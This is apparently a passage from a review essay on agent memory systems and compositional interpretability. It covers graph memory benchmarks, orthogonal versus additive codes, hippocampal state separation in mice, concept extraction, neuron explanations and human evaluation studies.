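An external graph resembles associative memory more than geometric memory, because it records each relation separately and exactly. Software can follow several edges one explicit step at a time, which is easier than chaining lookups inside a network. Building the graph still requires determining which mentions belong to the same node. For example, two people called Ann have to be kept apart, as do two identical-looking squares in a clone-structured graph.

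### When a graph is worth the cost

Zhou and colleagues compared 12 memory systems with two simpler methods, one that put the raw history in the prompt and one that retrieved similar passages. Two of the researchers work at MemTensor, which appears to have developed MemOS, one of the systems tested. The MemOS results therefore need independent confirmation.

No design was best on every test. Graph-based systems led on LongMemEval, which requires combining facts from several conversations. A language model acting as judge accepted 48 percent of Zep's answers, the highest share. Systems without a graph led on DB-Bench, where an agent carries out a series of database operations. MemoChat, which keeps structured notes in the prompt, completed 55.4 percent of the tasks. Giving the model the raw history produced the most outputs that exactly matched the reference, at 48.2 percent. Later operations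 depend on what earlier ones changed, and a detailed record preserves their order.

Graphs were the most reliable when facts changed. In a log that only grows, a search for Ann's home may return both Leeds and York, or only the outdated one. Zhou and colleagues found that systems using such logs often returned old facts. Systems that extracted separate facts also had trouble replacing the right one.

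The results for questions about time are less clear. Zhou and colleagues credit graphs and time-aware stores with helping to reconstruct the order of events on LongMemEval, but also conclude that graph-based systems struggle with temporal reasoning. On these questions, the raw history still did better than most memory systems. Zhou and colleagues suggest that summarizing and merging records often removes clues about when something happened.

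Building a graph takes a lot of computation because a language model has to identify the relations in the incoming text. The most structured systems took orders of magnitude longer than simple stores to build their indexes and answer queries, and they were not consistently more accurate. Updating only the affected part of a store was more efficient than reorganizing all of it.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the graph. Zep also differs from a log in how it extracts facts, searches and handles updates, so any of these could explain its lead. Zhou and colleagues also changed one component at a time in some systems. Using a language model to extract finer details made retrieval slightly more precise but made reasoning that combined several facts much worse.

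The tests may favour simple methods. Jiang and colleagues point out that the conversations in LoCoMo, another test in the comparison, average about 20,000 tokens, while many models can read 128,000 or more at once. A model can therefore answer from the full text without a memory system. One version of LongMemEval exceeds a million tokens, which makes it a better test of memory. Jiang and colleagues base their warning on the size and structure of the datasets, not on how well models perform without external memory.

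An agent can also keep both the complete conversation log and the graph extracted from it. Keeping the log lets software rebuild the graph if the first extraction missed something, since the original conversation cannot be recovered from the graph.

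## Whether composition makes concepts more distinct and more interpretable

Reusing parts can make it harder for a memory to keep similar things apart, even when the parts themselves are distinct. A network might represent "red" and "square" in completely separate directions, but its vectors for a red square and a red circle would still overlap because both include "red".

### Distinct parts and overlapping wholes

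Let *r*, *s* and *c* be orthogonal unit vectors for red, square and circle. If a network represents an object by adding the vectors for its parts, the red square is *r* + *s* and the red circle is *r* + *c*. Their dot product is 1, because *r* · *r* = 1 and the other products are zero. Both sums have length √2, so the cosine between them is 1/(√2 × √2) = 1/2. A conjunctive code can instead give each object its own orthogonal vector, so that the cosine between any two objects is 0. When part vectors are added, objects that share more of their parts overlap more, and two objects with nine of their ten parts in common have a cosine of 0.9.

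This overlap lets learning carry over from one object to another. Suppose training a linear readout for edibility on one edible red square sets its weights to (*r* + *s*)/2. The red square then scores 1, a red circle 1/2 and a blue circle 0. With a conjunctive code, the red circle would also score 0. The red circle's score of 1/2 helps if red things are generally edible, but further training has to correct it if only red squares are.

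A tensor product avoids the overlap. Red bound to square and red bound to circle share a filler but have orthogonal roles, so their cosine is 1 × 0 = 0. Although both are built from the same reusable vectors, training a linear readout on one does not help it read the other. A system whose wholes are orthogonal may therefore still build them from parts, but not by simply summing equally long parts if the wholes have a part in common.

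All of this is compatible with the orthogonality that Uselis and colleagues derived as a condition for generalization, because their condition applies to the directions of different concepts, not to whole objects.

### Similar places that grow apart in the hippocampus

Some tasks reward an animal for telling similar situations apart. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) trained 11 mice to run along a 230-centimetre virtual corridor. On each trial, water was available at only one of two marked places, one near and one far, and a pattern on the walls early in the corridor indicated which. Everything else looked the same on both kinds of trial, including four grey stretches of wall, so the mouse had to remember the pattern after passing it.

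Sun and colleagues used a microscope to record an average of about 4,700 neurons per mouse in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, and followed most of these neurons across days. In the first session, most mice had moderately similar activity in all four grey stretches, but this similarity had fallen significantly by the third session. Activity in near and far trials also became less similar, usually first just before the far reward place and then just before the near one. At both places, activity in near trials ended up almost orthogonal to activity in far trials.

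The mice's behaviour improved over the same period. They first licked everywhere, then at both reward places, then stopped licking once they had received water, and finally licked only at the correct place.

In most mice, the hippocampus represented the beginning and end of the corridor similarly in near and far trials. This makes sense because a mouse that has collected its reward knows nothing about the next trial until it sees the next pattern. The hippocampus seems to have separated the two trial types only where they required different expectations. If it had instead added orthogonal vectors of equal length for position and trial type, the cosine between near and far trials would have been 1/2 at every position.

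Many networks can do this task without such a separation. Sun and colleagues compared the mice with several models. They trained most of these to predict what the mouse would see next, but the spiking network had no explicit task and learned only from the timing of its neurons' activity:

| Model | Separates the states by the end | Separates them in the same order as the mice |
|---|---|---|
| Clone-structured graph | Yes | Yes |
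| Recurrent network whose units compete through a softmax function | Yes | No |
| Spiking network with competition and a Hebbian rule | Yes | No |
| Standard recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers | No | – |

The models in the last row still predicted well. A readout uses only some directions of the activity, so two states can differ in those directions and overlap in all the others. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, did separate the states when Sun and colleagues penalized similarity between the two kinds of trial. Accurate prediction alone therefore does not require orthogonal states, which depend on the network's design and training objective.

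The order of separation is the main evidence for the clone model. But this order is an average across mice that varied considerably, and Sun and colleagues did not interfere with the neurons to test the mechanism. They also leave open how the brain might carry out the model's learning procedure.

Separate states can still be reused. Three of the mice learned the same task with new patterns in an average of 147 trials, compared with 483 for the original patterns. Their hippocampal activity stayed much the same except where the patterns appeared. Some of the faster learning may have come from general familiarity with the corridor, but the activity suggests that the mice reused a whole sequence of states, each nearly orthogonal to the states for similar-looking parts of the corridor, and attached the new patterns to it.

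### Extracting concepts that add up

People who interpret networks usually want concepts that combine predictably. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, call the vectors for two concepts compositional if

R(*white*, *small*) = *w*₁R(*white*) + *w*₂R(*small*),

where R gives the vector for a concept or combination and both weights are positive. They found that earlier methods often fail this test. One method found a direction for white birds and another for small birds in CLIP, but the images closest to the sum were not of small white birds.

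Researchers studied what compositional concepts look like using images and texts with known labels, including simple objects in three colours and three shapes, birds in three colours and three sizes, and true or false statements on three topics. They subtracted the overall average from every activation vector, then averaged the vectors for each label to represent that concept. Concepts from different attributes, such as red and sphere, were nearly orthogonal, while concepts from the same attribute, such as red and blue, were not.

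This pattern is weaker evidence of composition than it appears. If the three colours are equally common, their vectors must add up to zero after the overall average is subtracted, so they cannot all be at right angles to one another. Three colour vectors that started out orthogonal and equal in length would have cosines of −1/2 after the subtraction. The orthogonality between attributes can also arise without reusable parts. If each of the nine coloured shapes has its own unrelated random vector in a high-dimensional space, the colour vectors will still be nearly orthogonal to the shape vectors after the same subtraction and averaging. Stein and colleagues prove that their pattern is likely in high dimensions, but they too assume random vectors for the combinations. Testing whether the concept vectors add up to the vectors for real examples gives better evidence.

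Their method, Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), builds the pattern into the search and needs no labels. It finds a whole attribute at a time:

1. Choose a small subspace and project all the activation vectors onto it.
2. Group the projected vectors into clusters by direction. The centre of each cluster is a candidate concept.
3. Adjust the subspace so that vectors lie closer to their own cluster and farther from the others, while keeping the centres close to those of the same clusters in the full space.
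4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clusters settle, then save the concepts.
5. Remove the subspace from all the activation vectors and start again.

Step 5 makes every later attribute orthogonal to the earlier ones, while concepts within an attribute can overlap. The researchers' summary on the DebugML website contrasts this with principal component analysis (PCA), which forces all concepts to be orthogonal, and ACE, a clustering method with no orthogonality requirement. Anyone using CCE has to choose the number of attributes, the number of concepts in each and the size of the subspaces.

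Stein and colleagues measured composition in two ways. The reconstruction error is the average length of the vector left after subtracting the best positive combination of the concepts in an activation's labels from that activation. The prediction score measures how well a linear model can use the scores for two concepts, such as "red" and "sphere", to detect their combination, "red sphere".

| Method | Error: objects | Error: birds | Error: statements | Prediction: objects | Prediction: birds | Prediction: statements |
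|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of labelled examples | 3.162 | 0.462 | 3.743 | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| CCE | 3.163 | 0.459 | 3.689 | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| PCA | 3.684 | 0.472 | 3.975 | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| ACE | 3.474 | 0.496 | 3.727 | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Dictionary learning | 3.367 | 0.498 | 3.708 | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| Random vectors | 4.925 | 0.545 | 4.348 | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

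CCE had the lowest error of the unsupervised methods on all three datasets, but it had the best prediction score only for the simple objects. For birds, three older methods scored slightly higher, and the labelled averages scored much higher than any of them. These concepts also explain little of a vector. For birds, even the labelled averages reduced the error by only about 15 percent compared with random vectors. An image of a bird contains a background, a pose and much else that the colour and size labels leave out.

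The other tests used full datasets of birds, skin lesions, statements and news posts. Linear classifiers given only concept scores did poorly with few CCE concepts, but with enough of them they outperformed classifiers given concepts from other unsupervised methods. On birds and skin lesions, they also beat classifiers that used the activation vectors directly. These results show that the concepts are useful for classification, but not that they are easier to understand. People still have to name each concept by looking at its top examples. In one case, adding the directions for "white birds" and "birds in hands" picked out white birds in hands.

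Stein and colleagues acknowledge that some meanings do not combine in this way. For example, "hot" and "dog" do not add up to "hot dog". Their definition also cannot distinguish a small thing that is a blue car from a blue thing that is a small car.

Later researchers have taken up the goal, but there seems to be no independent test of CCE itself. *Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability* (2026) introduces another method and scores it on individual concepts and on images generated from several concepts. These scores measure how well the concepts rebuild an image, which again differs from how well a person understands them.

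### Logical formulas for single neurons

CCE combines concepts by adding vectors, but people also combine them with words such as "and", "or" and "not". In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used these words to describe what activates a single neuron. They described one neuron in an image classifier as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

To choose a formula, they marked the parts of images where the neuron was most active (the top 0.5 percent of its activity) and compared them with the parts that people had labelled "water", "river" and so on. The score is

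IoU = (area in both) / (area in either),

which stands for intersection over union and is 1 for a perfect match. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, and "water" covers 60 pixels, 30 of them among the 100. The score is 30/130, or about 0.23. If "river" adds 40 pixels, 30 of them active, "water OR river" scores 60/140, or 0.43. If "AND NOT blue" then removes 30 pixels, only 5 of them active, the score rises to 55/115, or 0.48.

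With 1,198 concepts and three connectives (AND, OR and AND NOT), there are about 15 billion possible formulas of up to three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends only those.

In a network trained to recognize scenes, the average score rose 68 percent, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Even so, the description and the active area shared only about a tenth of their combined area on average. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69 percent responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated things.

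They then tested whether the network was more accurate on inputs that activated neurons with better-fitting formulas. In the scene network, a better fit went with higher accuracy (*r* = 0.31), but in a network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, it went with lower accuracy (*r* = −0.60).

The difference probably comes from the available concepts. Objects and colours are relevant to recognizing a scene, but the formulas for the language network could refer only to individual words, parts of speech and the overlap between the two sentences. A neuron that fits such a formula well may be implementing a crude rule. One neuron, for example, responded to "nobody" in the second sentence and favoured the answer "contradiction". When Mu and Andreas changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly answered that the new sentence contradicted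 one about three women preparing a meal. So a network whose neurons are easy to describe is not necessarily better, because a clear description can reveal a fault.

Mu and Andreas caution against treating the formulas as causal proof. A missing formula is also only weak evidence that the network lacks a concept, because the dataset may not label the concept or the network may spread it over many neurons.

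### Is a longer formula easier to understand?

A longer formula usually fits better simply because it can combine more concepts. Raising the limit from three concepts to ten can never lower the best score, since every shorter formula is still allowed. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) warns that length can raise the score artificially. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, add that with no limit on length the best possible score would approach 1. They consider long formulas unhelpful to users and note that researchers usually allow only about three concepts.

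For one neuron studied by Mu and Andreas, the best single label was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula with three concepts scored 0.12, and one with ten scored 0.17. The ten-concept formula listed bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and several similar places, but excluded football fields and railings. It corrects the misleading first label, but most people would find "sports fields, except football fields" easier to remember. Another neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but the labels did not include vertical rails, so the search returned an odd list for a simple pattern.

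The order of the connectives can mislead readers too. La Rosa and Gilpin found that beam search had missed the best formula, or an equally good one that combined the concepts differently, for 9 to 39 percent of neurons in three image networks. One formula was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the neuron responds to ball pits only outside dining rooms, but the dataset contained no ball pits in dining rooms to test this. "(Flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has the same score and does not exclude ball pits in dining rooms. The better formulas improved the fit only slightly, from an average of 0.073 to 0.077 in one network, but could change the meaning much more.

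The number of concepts in a formula is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to understand. A better measure would also account for the vocabulary, since one familiar word can replace a long list.

### Description length as a stand-in for interpretability

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose such a measure. They require an explanation to assign a meaning to each part of a network so that the parts together account for the network's behaviour. Among explanations that do this accurately enough, they prefer the shortest. They use compression to compare explanations, whereas Elmoznino and colleagues used it to measure how compositional a representation is.

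Nobody can directly measure the length of an explanation in a person's head, so they use an upper limit with two components:

L = L(representation) + L(interpretation).

The number of bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect can be calculated from the network alone, but the number needed to relate those parts to concepts a person already has cannot.

Suppose a network identifies both the animal in a picture and its colour, and describing the network as one tangled block takes 1,000 bits. A researcher rewrites it, without changing what it computes, as an animal part and a colour part of 300 bits each, plus 50 bits for the connections. The new description is 350 bits shorter. If relating the new parts to human concepts takes 200 more bits than relating the original block did, the explanation as a whole is 150 bits shorter. If it takes 500 more bits, the explanation is 150 bits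 longer. Gauderis and colleagues call this comparison the parsimony criterion.

Splitting a network into more parts makes each part simpler, but it is not always an improvement. The connections between the parts take longer to describe, and a person may be unable to follow how thousands of parts interact.

The accuracy requirement applies to each part as well as the final output. This matters for fractured representations, where networks compute the same output in different ways. An explanation that matched only the output could describe neat, reusable parts that the network does not have.

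The link between short descriptions and human understanding depends on a conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), the weak principle of explanatory optimism. It holds, roughly, that if a system has learned to explain its task, people can understand most of its important behaviour as long as the explanations are not too complex. The intuition is that a successful network will rely on regularities in the world that people also use. This is plausible for animals and colours, but a network could also succeed by using regularities for which people have no concepts, and a short description would not make those regularities familiar.

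Gauderis and colleagues can guarantee that compression improves an explanation only if the code gives shorter descriptions to networks that are easier to interpret. Their theorems do not assume the conjecture, but meeting this condition requires finding out which parts people understand and then designing a code that favours them. Gauderis and colleagues also note that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so are a poor model of human readers. The paper is theoretical and does not test whether people understand shorter explanations better.

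### Tests with people

Very few recent studies test whether combining concepts helps people predict or control a model. In the closest, *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 465 participants studied images along with a classifier's answers and explanations of those answers, then predicted its answers to new images. The tasks involved pairs of similar animals, such as huskies and wolves. VisionLogic explains each answer by adding internal features in order of importance until they reproduce it, and shows which regions of the image activate those features. Participants predicted the classifier more accurately with these explanations than with those from ACE or CRAFT, two other concept-based methods, in all three tasks, though the advantage over both was statistically significant in only two.

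This is good evidence that concept-based explanations can help people predict a model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of composition. VisionLogic also checks each region by blurring it and seeing whether the feature switches off, and that check could explain the improvement. Many of its explanations also contain few features to combine, with a median per image of between one and seven, depending on the network. A direct test would give two groups the same concepts, show only one group how those concepts combine, and ask both to predict the model's answers to unfamiliar combinations.

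Other studies ask people to judge explanations rather than predict a model's behavior. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025), participants rated formulas of up to three concepts on precision, relevance and how well they matched a neuron's active regions. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched and named individual concepts. In *ConceptViz* (2025), 12 computer science students used a visual tool to explore and steer single latents of sparse autoencoders. These studies can show whether people recognize a concept or find a tool useful, but not whether they can work out what two concepts will do together.

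*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) gives more direct evidence that software can control a model with combined concepts. It represents each concept by a matrix that preserves activity in some directions and weakens it in others. These matrices can be combined to represent "both concepts" or "one but not the other". The experiment gave Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model, 300 multiple-choice questions for each of two pairs of concepts. In each question, one answer matched both concepts, two matched one each, and the fourth was neutral. For one pair, the steering clearly favoured the intended answers. But the test measured the probabilities the model assigned to fixed answers, with no human users, so it does not show whether people could choose and combine concepts to get the behaviour they want.
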